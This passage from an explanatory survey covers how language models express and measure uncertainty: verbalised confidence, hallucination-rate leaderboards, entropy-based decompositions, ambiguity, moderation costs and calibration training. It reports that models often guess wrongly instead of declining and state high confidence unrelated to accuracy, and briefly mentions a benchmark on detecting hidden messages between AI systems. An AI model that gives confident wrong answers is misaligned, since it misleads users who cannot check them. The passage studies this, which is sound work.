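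Training on human preferences rewards whatever the raters like, so if they like confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that developers' preference data is biased against hedged text. Raters' opinions can also influence what the model learns, because someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to prefer the answer "Sydney".

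Later training can also teach a model to report its uncertainty well. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state confidence levels that matched its accuracy, and these still matched moderately well on unfamiliar kinds of questions. So a hedge from a current model may reflect its training text, its raters' preferences or its actual chance of being right, and only testing can distinguish these.

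### Does verbalised confidence match anything?

Work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 suggested that, with careful prompting, models' estimates of their own accuracy improved as the models became more capable. Two years later, Kapoor and colleagues found no such improvement in calibration among open models that had to write out their answers. The best model's prompted confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than an estimator trained on graded answers from their weakest model. Training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the prompting methods. But a probe on unchanged activations typically did not carry over well to new kinds of questions. For that, the researchers also had to adjust the model slightly, so the information was not readily available in the original activations.

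Müller and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, using 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from open models of up to 70 billion parameters. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of a handful of high numbers. Scores from models trained only to follow instructions had no meaningful relationship with accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially the gpt-oss family on difficult questions. P(True) also failed. Several models gave nearly every answer a score close to 100%.

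Answer frequency predicted accuracy much better than verbalised confidence did. The more often a model gave the same answer in ten attempts, the more likely that answer was to be right. The models' behaviour therefore contained information about their accuracy that their verbalised confidence left out. The test did not include probes or the largest commercial models, which may report their confidence more accurately.

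Studies that report only an average calibration error can hide this failure. If a model gets 90% of questions right and reports 90% confidence every time, its average calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the wrong answers. Müller and colleagues found similar real cases and recommend examining the full relationship between confidence and accuracy.

### How often leading models guess

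A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this on factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When it announced the test, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy or were public and added new ones, so later scores are not directly comparable with the originals (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

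Artificial Analysis' *hallucination rate* is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports late October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are for the models' high or maximum effort settings.

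A high hallucination rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, with 79% of the questions answered correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% or so are partial or declined, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort answers only 58% correctly, but gives a wrong answer to only about 5% of the questions. Fable is the better choice for someone who needs as many right answers as possible, though people who can't easily check the answers may prefer Carbon.

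Knowing more and admitting ignorance are evidently separate abilities. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of just 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Wrong answers also aren't always guesses. A model that had learned a common false belief might give the same wrong answer every time with high confidence, and the hallucination rate would count this the same as making up someone's birthday.

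### The objection that a model has no beliefs

One could object that a language model has no uncertainty of its own to measure, because only someone with beliefs can be unsure and a model only produces text. If so, "I am not sure" would not describe any state of the model, and asking whether it is true of the model would be a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether models can make assertions, let alone sincere ones.

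In a related experiment, *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models understand the connection between assertion and belief. The models judged sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", spoken by a fictional character, Robin. Both halves could be true, but it is absurd for Robin to assert them together, because stating something plainly implies that the speaker believes it. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this puzzle in 1942. The models generally rated such sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentence more often, by an average of 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it.

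Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations could explain what Robin had said. Their answers often conflicted. Most of the models answered that Robin would not say the odd sentence if she disbelieved something despite good evidence for it, but then gave that situation as an explanation for the sentence. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, without working out what a speaker must believe. The experiment concerned Robin's beliefs, so it does not show whether a model's own "I am not sure" tracks any uncertainty in the model.

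We can test a reported probability without settling whether the model has beliefs. A weather service's computer has no beliefs about rain, but anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather. We can also test a hedge by checking whether a model's answers are wrong more often when it adds "I am not sure".

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, extend this approach by creating simulated worlds where they can calculate the correct probability exactly. In one of these worlds, a model reads a description of a scientific paper and estimates the chance that a journal or conference will accept it. The description leaves out some of the factors that decide the outcome, so even a perfect predictor would remain unsure. For one paper, the correct probability is 86%. The researchers score each estimate by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the correct probability, which is zero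 for a perfect estimate. An estimate of 80% would score about 0.01 and an estimate of 99% about 0.25, although both predict acceptance.

Of 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra had the best average score on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the best on predicting loan defaults and detecting hidden messages between AI systems. These comparisons are meaningful even if none of the models has beliefs.

The reply does not show that a model is sincere, or which of the four measures is its own. For most users, the most useful measure is the one that best predicts whether the answer is right. The reply also depends on outcomes that someone can check. Nobody can yet check which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, so the only reason to trust a model's 40% for many worlds is its record on other questions, which may be a poor guide to this one.

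## Why one probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty it carries

When a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, those numbers may accurately reflect a 60 to 40 split among informed people, or they may reflect the model's uncertainty about a single right answer. The output is the same in both cases, and Tomov and colleagues proved that no calculation on the output alone can distinguish them. Their proof uses entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, two quantities from information theory.

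### Entropy and divergence

Both quantities are based on *surprise*, another name for the negative-logarithm penalty that language models are trained to minimise. An outcome with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 0.6 has a surprise of 0.511, and one with a probability of 0.4 has a surprise of 0.916. The unit is the *nat*, which means that the logarithm is the natural one.

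*Entropy* is the average surprise for someone who knows the true probabilities. If one outcome happens 60% of the time and another 40%, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673. With two outcomes, entropy ranges from 0, when one is certain, to 0.693, when they are equally likely.

*KL divergence* is the extra average surprise that comes from using the wrong probabilities. When two outcomes have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, someone who uses those probabilities has an average surprise of 0.673 and a divergence of zero. Someone who gives the outcomes 0.9 and 0.1 has an average surprise of 0.984, so the divergence is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311.

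The total average surprise is the *cross-entropy*, which is the sum of the two:

cross-entropy = entropy of the true distribution + KL divergence of the model from it

Tomov and colleagues count the entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model would face it. They count the divergence as epistemic uncertainty, because a better model could remove it. For a model whose output is (0.6, 0.4), the parts depend entirely on the true distribution:

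| True distribution | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.551 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

The first row could describe a model that predicts what a randomly chosen dermatologist will say about a photograph when 60% of dermatologists would call the lesion malignant. The third row could describe a model that gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40% as the capital of Australia. The entropy of the model's output is 0.673 in every row, so measuring it does not help identify which row applies.

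### The impossibility result

The proof covers any score computed from the output, such as its entropy, its highest probability or the gap between its top two probabilities. For any output, the epistemic part is zero if the true distribution matches the output, and large if the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely. With *K* possible answers, that answer has a probability of at most 1/*K*, so the epistemic part is at least the logarithm of *K*. The score is the same in both cases because the output is the same. For example, with the output (0.6, 0.4), the epistemic part could be 0 or 0.916.

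Asking the model the same question thousands of times will establish more precisely that it gives the first answer 60% of the time, but it won't show why.

### Why sampling and ensembles work on trivia

Researchers have nevertheless had good results from measuring how much a model's answers vary. Tomov and colleagues explain that those tests mostly used questions with one right answer. For such questions, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives the right answer. If the answers vary a lot, none of them has a high probability, including the right one, so the epistemic part must be large. For example, an output of (0.6, 0.4) gives the right answer at most 0.6, so the epistemic part is at least 0.511.

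Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. But if the model's average penalty is low, confident mistakes must be rare. Suppose the average is 0.2 and the model assigns its top answer a probability of at least 99% on 80% of the questions. Each wrong answer among these adds a penalty of at least 4.6. If more than about 5% of them were wrong, those mistakes alone would raise the average above 0.2.

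An *ensemble* is a group of models that answer the same question. Researchers usually measure disagreement among the models by *mutual information*, which is the entropy of the group's average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so when there is one right answer, strong disagreement guarantees that the average prediction is some way from the truth.

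That guarantee no longer holds when several answers are right. Suppose three models each name a different drug for type 2 diabetes with complete certainty, and the true distribution gives each drug a probability of one third. The models disagree as much as three models can, with a mutual information of 1.10 nats, but their average prediction matches the true distribution exactly.

### How far the methods fell

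To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a known probability for each. They took two existing collections of questions and estimated the probabilities by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the question's key words. For a question asking for an essential component of the fire triangle, they counted 31 mentions for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. They named the resulting datasets MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions).

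The researchers tested three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. They scored every method by how often it correctly picked which of two questions had the larger epistemic part, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the method measures | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation or probability of one model's answers | 0.69–0.91 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
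| Activations, with a trained probe | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble had the most consistent scores on trivia but did no better than guessing on MAQA\*. On the questions with the widest spread of right answers, many of the methods tended to rank them backwards. This makes sense because when the truth is spread over many answers, a model that varies its answers is closer to the truth than one that always gives the same answer.

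Treating Wikipedia's counts as the truth is debatable. All three components are correct answers, so how often Wikipedia mentions "fuel" is not the probability that "fuel" is correct. A model that answers "oxygen" 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time is never wrong, but its epistemic part is about 2.2 nats. On a question with one right answer, a model would have to give that answer a probability of only 11% to do as badly. The researchers checked that other large text collections give similar proportions, but that supports the counts more than the decision to treat them as the truth.

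### What the proof leaves open

The proof defines epistemic uncertainty as distance from the truth, which differs from everyday doubt. A model that assigns 99% probability to a false answer has an epistemic part of at least 4.6 nats, although most people would call it wrong rather than unsure. Conversely, a model with no information about a coin might assign 50% to heads. If the coin is fair, the model's epistemic part is zero, even though a report that it is unsure whether the coin is fair would still be honest.

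The proof also applies only to the output distribution. It does not cover a model that supplies further information, such as an estimate that 60% of specialists favour an answer and a separate 90% probability that the answer is right. A model's activations could also contain further information. The probes in the experiment also did badly on questions with several right answers, but this result covers only the probes and models tested, and other probes might do better.

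Tomov and colleagues cite 2024 work by Johnson and colleagues, who trained models to predict pairs of answers to the same question. If a model has learned that people split 60 to 40, one person's answer should not change its prediction for the next person. If the first answer does change the prediction, the model was missing information about how people answer.

### Several valid answers and unclear questions

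*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares how 16 ways of measuring uncertainty are affected when a question has several right answers and when it leaves out essential information. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another has several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information, such as which region "that region" refers to, so the model should ask what the user means.

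When a question had several valid answers, the uncertainty scores were too high, so correct answers looked like errors. A model that knows four equally good answers and gives each 25% has a surprise of 1.39 for each, the same as a model that gives the only right answer 25%.

On unclear questions, by contrast, the models usually gave consistent answers based on one interpretation, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification on the 539 unclear questions, and the other four models each did so at most 3.5% of the time. The instructions probably contributed, because they required a reply of one short sentence containing only the answer.

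The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked the worst answers first, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. Averaged over the five models, all 16 methods did worse when questions had several valid answers or were unclear. Verbalised confidence fell furthest when there were several valid answers, from 0.61 to 0.26. With GPT-4.1, it was by far the best method on clear, single-answer questions, at 0.86, but it fell to about 0.30 on each of the other two kinds. So even a model that rates its own answers well on ordinary questions may rate them poorly on these.

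Two of the smaller models were exceptions. With one, 4 of the 16 methods did slightly better on questions with several valid answers, and with the other, 7 did. The researchers suggest that these models may have learned only one of the answers and so kept giving it. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using five methods that need only the models' replies, showed the same overall decline. All the questions were short, factual and in English.

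### Disagreement and costly mistakes in moderation

Content moderation shows why it matters which kind of uncertainty a score measures. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) audited a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 online comments. The dataset records the share of human raters who called each comment toxic.

Yadav first tested whether the model was less confident about the comments that divided the raters. The model's *native confidence* is low when its probability of toxicity is near 50% and high when it is near 0 or 100%. Low native confidence detected the most disputed quarter of the comments with an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For instance, the model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which only 59% of raters called toxic.

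Extra questions to the model cost almost nothing, so Yadav also asked it whether each comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. The average entropy of these six answers, which Yadav calls their spread, scored 0.75. When the model was uncertain about several kinds of toxicity, people tended to disagree about the comment. Asking instead about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets scored only 0.52, so the choice of sub-questions matters.

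The ranking reversed when the goal was to avoid serious mistakes. In Yadav's main example, the loss from leaving a comment up is 5 times the share of raters who call it toxic, the loss from removing it is the share who don't, and the loss from human review is 0.5. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it and reviewing it both have a loss of 0.5, so review has no advantage. If one rater in six does, leaving it up and removing it both have a loss of 0.83, so review reduces the loss by 0.33. The comments most worth reviewing are therefore ones that most raters consider acceptable.

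Yadav compared the overall cost of review policies, averaged over different amounts of review. Reviewing the comments with the lowest native confidence had a cost of 0.504. Using the spread of the sub-questions had a cost of 0.542, hardly better than the 0.546 for choosing at random. Native confidence also beat the spread in 12 of 15 combinations of costs.

This success was largely a coincidence. The model overestimates toxicity, so when it gives a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters call the comment toxic. This put its least confident judgements near the one-in-six point where review saves the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, reviewing the comments closest to 50% scored 0.554, worse than random. Using the expected cost calculated from the corrected probabilities scored 0.505, as good as native confidence, without relying on the model's overestimation.

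The audit covers one version of one model, and most of its comments come from a sample that deliberately included many disputed ones. The advantage of the sub-questions disappeared on a second dataset of 7,599 comments rated for hate speech, where their spread scored 0.52. For Google's Perspective, a specialist toxicity classifier, native confidence tracked disagreement better than the spread did. Because the costs depend on raters' votes, a "costly mistake" here means acting against many raters' opinions, and the audit can't show whether the model's confidence tracks anything beyond those opinions.

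### Clarifying the question

Several methods are meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by gathering more information than a single output contains. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. A model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each one. The researchers attribute variation in answers across versions to the question's ambiguity, and variation in answers to the same version to the model.

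*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who has won the most World Series in baseball, where "who" could mean a team or a player. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" for teams and "Yogi Berra" for players, the total entropy is 0.693 nats, and all of it comes from the ambiguity of the question. If the model's answers for players instead split 60 to 40 between Berra and another player, the total rises to 1.030 nats. The ambiguity still contributes 0.693, and the model's uncertainty about the player adds 0.337.

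Walha and colleagues also refined the method by measuring how similar answers are in meaning, whereas Hou and colleagues only sort them into same and different. On 200 real questions, the original method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.63 for one model and 0.60 for another. The refined method raised the first score to 0.69 and left the second at 0.60. Both methods did better than measuring the variation in answers to the original question, which scored 0.53 and 0.46, but they would still misclassify many questions. On artificial instructions written to be ambiguous, the refined method scored 0.86 with both models.

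A model can only clarify a question in ways that its own knowledge covers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model with knowledge of only one film has no basis for asking which the user means. The paper's method prompts a model for every plausible answer and a clarified question to match each one, then keeps the answers that the model gives again when prompted with the clarified question. This estimates how much of the ambiguity the model can recognise, which helps to decide whether it should answer, ask or decline.

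Clarification is less useful when experts disagree about a clear question. Hou and colleagues treat the variation that remains after clarification as the model's own uncertainty, which assumes that ambiguity in the question is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. But the question "Which interpretation of quantum mechanics do physicists favour?" can be clear and still have several true answers, because physicists favour different interpretations. If a model reproduced this spread of answers accurately, the method would still attribute the spread to the model's lack of knowledge.

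### Comparing models and detecting ambiguity

Comparing different models can expose mistakes that a single model makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar a model's answers are to one another and to other models' answers. The epistemic score is high when a model's answers are consistent with one another but differ from the other models' answers. Adding this score to the usual measure of self-consistency raised the AUROC for detecting GPT-4o's errors on a set of factual questions from 0.59 to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

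The method works best when there is one right answer, which fits the results of Tomov and colleagues. It did less well on tasks such as summarising, where models can disagree because there are many good summaries. It can also miss errors the models share. If they all learned the same popular myth from similar training text, they will agree and the epistemic score will be low.

Another approach is to estimate whether a question has several plausible answers and use that estimate to interpret the uncertainty score. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones. They weighted the two predictors by a classifier's estimate of how ambiguous the question was. For some uncertainty measures, using information about ambiguity improved error prediction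 by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale.

Their results also suggest that activations contain information about ambiguity that is hard to recover from the answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the usual uncertainty scores detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of about 0.54, while classifiers trained on activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. Such classifiers reached only 0.49 to 0.60 on questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, although that dataset has just 434 questions. This is the more discouraging result for a model that needs to recognise when experts disagree, because real expert disputes are more like questions with conflicting evidence than badly worded ones.

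### Sending experts only what the model doesn't know

Companies increasingly use language models as judges to rate other models' outputs, and pay people to check the doubtful cases. *BayesJudge* (2026) proposes choosing these cases by the total entropy of the estimated judgement. On 1,000 items from a dataset of summaries, this entropy tended to be higher where people disagreed. The average entropy of people's votes was 0.42 in the fifth of items with the lowest total entropy and 0.84 in the fifth with the highest. Total entropy can therefore help find disputed items, but if the judge can already predict reliably that people split evenly on an item, paying for another opinion adds little.

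Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, sends experts the items with little evidence of how people would label them. An LLM judge predicts how a group of people would label each item. A Bayesian regression, fitted to labels people have already given, estimates how many real labels that prediction is equivalent to. The total evidence for an item is this estimate plus the number of labels already collected for it.

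Suppose the judge predicts a 60–40 split and the regression values its prediction at five labels. For an item without any real labels, that counts as three votes for "yes" and two for "no". One more "yes" would raise the estimate from 60% to 67%. Another item has the same prediction and ten real labels, six "yes" and four "no", for a total of nine votes to six. One more "yes" would raise that estimate only to 62.5%. Both items have a total entropy of 0.673 nats, but the model divides it differently:

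| Item | Expected disagreement among people | Ignorance that another label could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| No real labels | 0.583 | 0.090 |
| Ten real labels | 0.641 | 0.032 |

The impossibility proof does not apply to this method because the method uses the amount of evidence behind the 60% as well as the 60% itself. Its epistemic part is also closer to the ordinary idea of doubt, since calculating it doesn't require knowing the truth.

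Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of 100 rolls from descriptions that ranged from uninformative to precise. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with that spread and −0.12 with the error. The model's stated confidence was much less useful. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it contained a weak hint, although the errors were almost the same.

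The second test used ChaosNLI, an inference dataset with 100 annotators' labels per item. Lail hid most of the labels and used each method to choose a tenth of the items for further labelling. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, a difference too small to show that the regression helped. The regression had estimated that nearly all of the judge's predictions were worth about five labels each, so the method's choices depended mostly on how many labels each item already had. Showing that the method can do better would require a dataset with many labels per item, on which the judge's predictions are much more accurate for some kinds of item than for others. Lail found no public dataset that met both conditions.

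## What a confidence score is measured and trained against

Researchers judge a model's probability of 0.6 by comparing it with the shares of annotators who gave each answer, the majority label, or a verified fact, depending on the study. Developers face the same choice when they train a model, because training moves its probabilities towards whichever of these supplied the labels.

### Why a model's probabilities follow its labels

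Suppose that a fraction *p* of the labels for some kind of question are "yes", and that a model gives "yes" a probability of *q*. Under *log loss*, the negative-logarithm penalty used to train language models, the penalty is −ln *q* when the label is "yes" and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is "no". The average is

average penalty = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)). It is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above *p*, so the average penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The calculation uses only how often the label is "yes", so it applies equally to opinions and facts.

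A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. Another proper rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, as in the earlier example of the dermatologists.

Suppose 60% of dermatologists would call a certain kind of lesion malignant from a photograph, and biopsies find cancer in 30% of such lesions. The best probability for a model to give depends on how the developers labelled the training photographs:

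| Label for each photograph | Best probability for "malignant" |
|---|---|
| The answer of one randomly chosen dermatologist | 0.60 |
| The biopsy result | 0.30 |
| The majority answer of five dermatologists | 0.68 |
| The majority answer of 101 dermatologists | 0.98 |

The last two figures are the chances that "malignant" wins the vote. With 101 voters, the majority verdict is almost always the same, so a model trained on majority labels should be nearly certain of it. Yet the profession is as divided as before, and most of these lesions are harmless.

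Developers who want the first kind of probability can also train on *soft labels*, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. A soft label of 60–40 gives the same average penalty as many single labels drawn from the same annotators, so one opinion per item can be enough if there are many items. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found this using annotators' ratings of the severity of bullying comments on Instagram. They adjusted a trained model's probabilities with a formula that has 12 fitted numbers. Fitting the formula to one label per comment gave a Brier score of 0.146 against the annotators' shares, the same as fitting it to all five labels. Fitting it to majority labels gave a worse score of 0.164.

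The derivation describes the best possible probabilities, which a real model may not reach. If a model can't tell two kinds of lesion apart, it can at best report the average of their probabilities. It may also fit its training labels too closely and become overconfident on new cases.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, such as those between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is (60/100) × 0.15 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.09.

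The result of a calibration test depends on what counts as right. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that common explanations of calibration, such as that an event with a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time, leave the event undefined. It could be that the model's answer is right, or that an annotator picks a particular label. When researchers test language classifiers, they usually count an answer as right if it matches the majority label.

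In their 2022 paper, Baan and colleagues showed that expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading when annotators disagree. They imagined an oracle, a classifier that outputs the exact share of annotators who chose each label for every item. Its top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But if 60 of 100 annotators chose that label for an item, the oracle's confidence is only 0.6, which is 0.4 below its accuracy. The oracle's ECE is therefore 1 minus the average share of annotators who chose the majority label.

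The researchers tested this on about 1,500 items from ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 votes per item. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, which means the majority label had 75% of the votes on average. To get a perfect ECE, the oracle would have to give 100% confidence on every item. RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier trained on one label per item, had a better ECE of 0.14, even though its top answer matched the majority only 74% of the time.

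The oracle's top answer wins the vote every time, so it is underconfident as a forecast of the winner, and ECE correctly measures that gap. But a good ECE isn't evidence that a model represents people's views or that its answers are true.

The majority label can also depend on how many people vote. Lee, An and Thorne (2023) note in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* that collecting 100 votes per item changed the majority label on 22% of ChaosNLI's items. A model's answers could therefore become "right" or "wrong" without any change in the model. The figure would be lower for ordinary data, which is less disputed than ChaosNLI's items.

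### Measuring the distance from people's answers

As an alternative, Baan and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares on each item. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% and the model gives 80%, 10% and 10%, the distance is 0.2. The oracle's distance is zero by definition.

They used both measures to examine *temperature scaling*, a common way to correct overconfidence. The method divides all of a model's raw output scores by the same number before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by a number above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing how the answers rank.

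| Classifier | ECE | Average distance from annotators' shares |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but only about 15% of the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares. Fewer items were very far from the annotators' shares, but fewer matched them almost exactly. This would be expected, since temperature scaling applies the same correction to every item and makes the probabilities more even whether the annotators agreed or not. Estimates from a random 20 of the 100 votes were much closer to the full shares than RoBERTa's probabilities were, before or after scaling.

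Bisharat and colleagues found a similar improvement on the Instagram comments, where temperature scaling reduced the distance by 17%, from 0.318 to 0.263. Their assessment is more favourable because they use the Brier score and count only the error that a model could remove. Five votes are a small sample, so even a model that gave the correct split among all potential annotators could not predict those votes exactly. Temperature scaling eliminated half of the removable error.

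Newer language models do not necessarily predict these shares well. When Lail asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the votes on ChaosNLI, its average error was a total variation distance of roughly 0.24, about three times the distance between two random halves of the annotators. This is about the same as RoBERTa's error, though measured on a larger set of items. GPT-5.6 Terra's stated confidence in these predictions averaged above 90 out of 100.

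A model could have a distance of zero on every question and still be wrong about facts. Most people believe that Los Angeles is west of Reno, according to *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, a paper on combining people's judgements, but Los Angeles is east of Reno because the coast of California curves inland. If 80% of people say "west", a model perfectly calibrated to people gives this false answer a probability of 0.8.

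Baan and colleagues propose their measure for tasks on which people inherently disagree, so this example does not count against their use of it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the broader claim that when data contain "genuine epistemic uncertainty", the annotators' distribution is itself the ground truth. This is plausible for one of the paper's examples, whether a message is polite. But by the standard definition, epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and the annotators' distribution is most likely to mislead when knowledge is missing.

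### Training confidence to match agreement

*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* presents a method called DPUA ("disagreement perception and uncertainty alignment"), which trains a model's confidence to match agreement among annotators. The paper applies it to sarcasm, positive or negative emotion, and offensiveness, using texts each labelled by three to six people.

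For every text, the researchers calculate the share of annotators behind the majority label. They then give GPT-4o the label and the shares, and ask it to explain why the label fits and what might lead people to disagree. These explanations become training examples for the model.

In the first phase of training, the model learns to produce a label, an explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The label counts three times as much in the training penalty when five annotators are unanimous as when they split three to two. The explanation counts five times as much when they split as when they are unanimous. The model therefore learns what sarcasm is mostly from clear cases and how to describe possible disagreement mostly from disputed ones.

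The second phase is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each text, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Part of the reward comes from GPT-4o-mini, which compares the explanation with GPT-4o's. The rest depends on the confidence:

confidence reward = 1 − |*c* − *s*|

Here *c* is the model's confidence in the label it chose, and *s* is the share of annotators who chose the same label. If three of five annotators call a text offensive, *s* is 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive":

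| Label | Confidence | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Offensive | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Not offensive | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Not offensive | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The reward is highest for answering "offensive" with a confidence of exactly 0.6. Choosing the minority's label with low confidence earns more than choosing the majority's label with high confidence, so this part of the reward depends mainly on how closely the confidence matches the size of the split.

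The formula needs several labels for each text. If developers compared the confidence with one random annotator at a time, the average reward for "offensive" would be 0.6*c* + 0.4(1 − *c*), which is highest when *c* is 1, so the formula would train the model to be overconfident. Log loss and the Brier score avoid this problem because they are proper even with single labels.

One test text asks why a mayor looks "like a Soy version of Justin Trudeau", and three of five annotators found it offensive. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen-3 labelled it normal with 0.95 confidence, which would earn a reward of 0.45. After DPUA, the model labelled it offensive with 0.75 confidence, which would earn 0.85, and added in its explanation that some readers might take the line as black humour.

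The average gap between Qwen-3's confidence and the annotators' shares fell on all three tasks:

| Task | Before training | Trained on majority labels | Also trained on explanations and confidence | DPUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.423 | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| Emotion | 0.235 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Offensiveness | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.160 |

DPUA also matched the majority label 84% to 86% of the time, slightly more often than a model trained only on majority labels. Most of the improvement in confidence came from including explanations and confidence scores in ordinary training, and the special weights and rewards added a little more. There may not be much room for further improvement. If 60% of all readers would find a text offensive, the share among five random readers differs from 60% by about 17 percentage points on average, so even a perfect predictor would have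 an average gap of about 0.17 on such texts.

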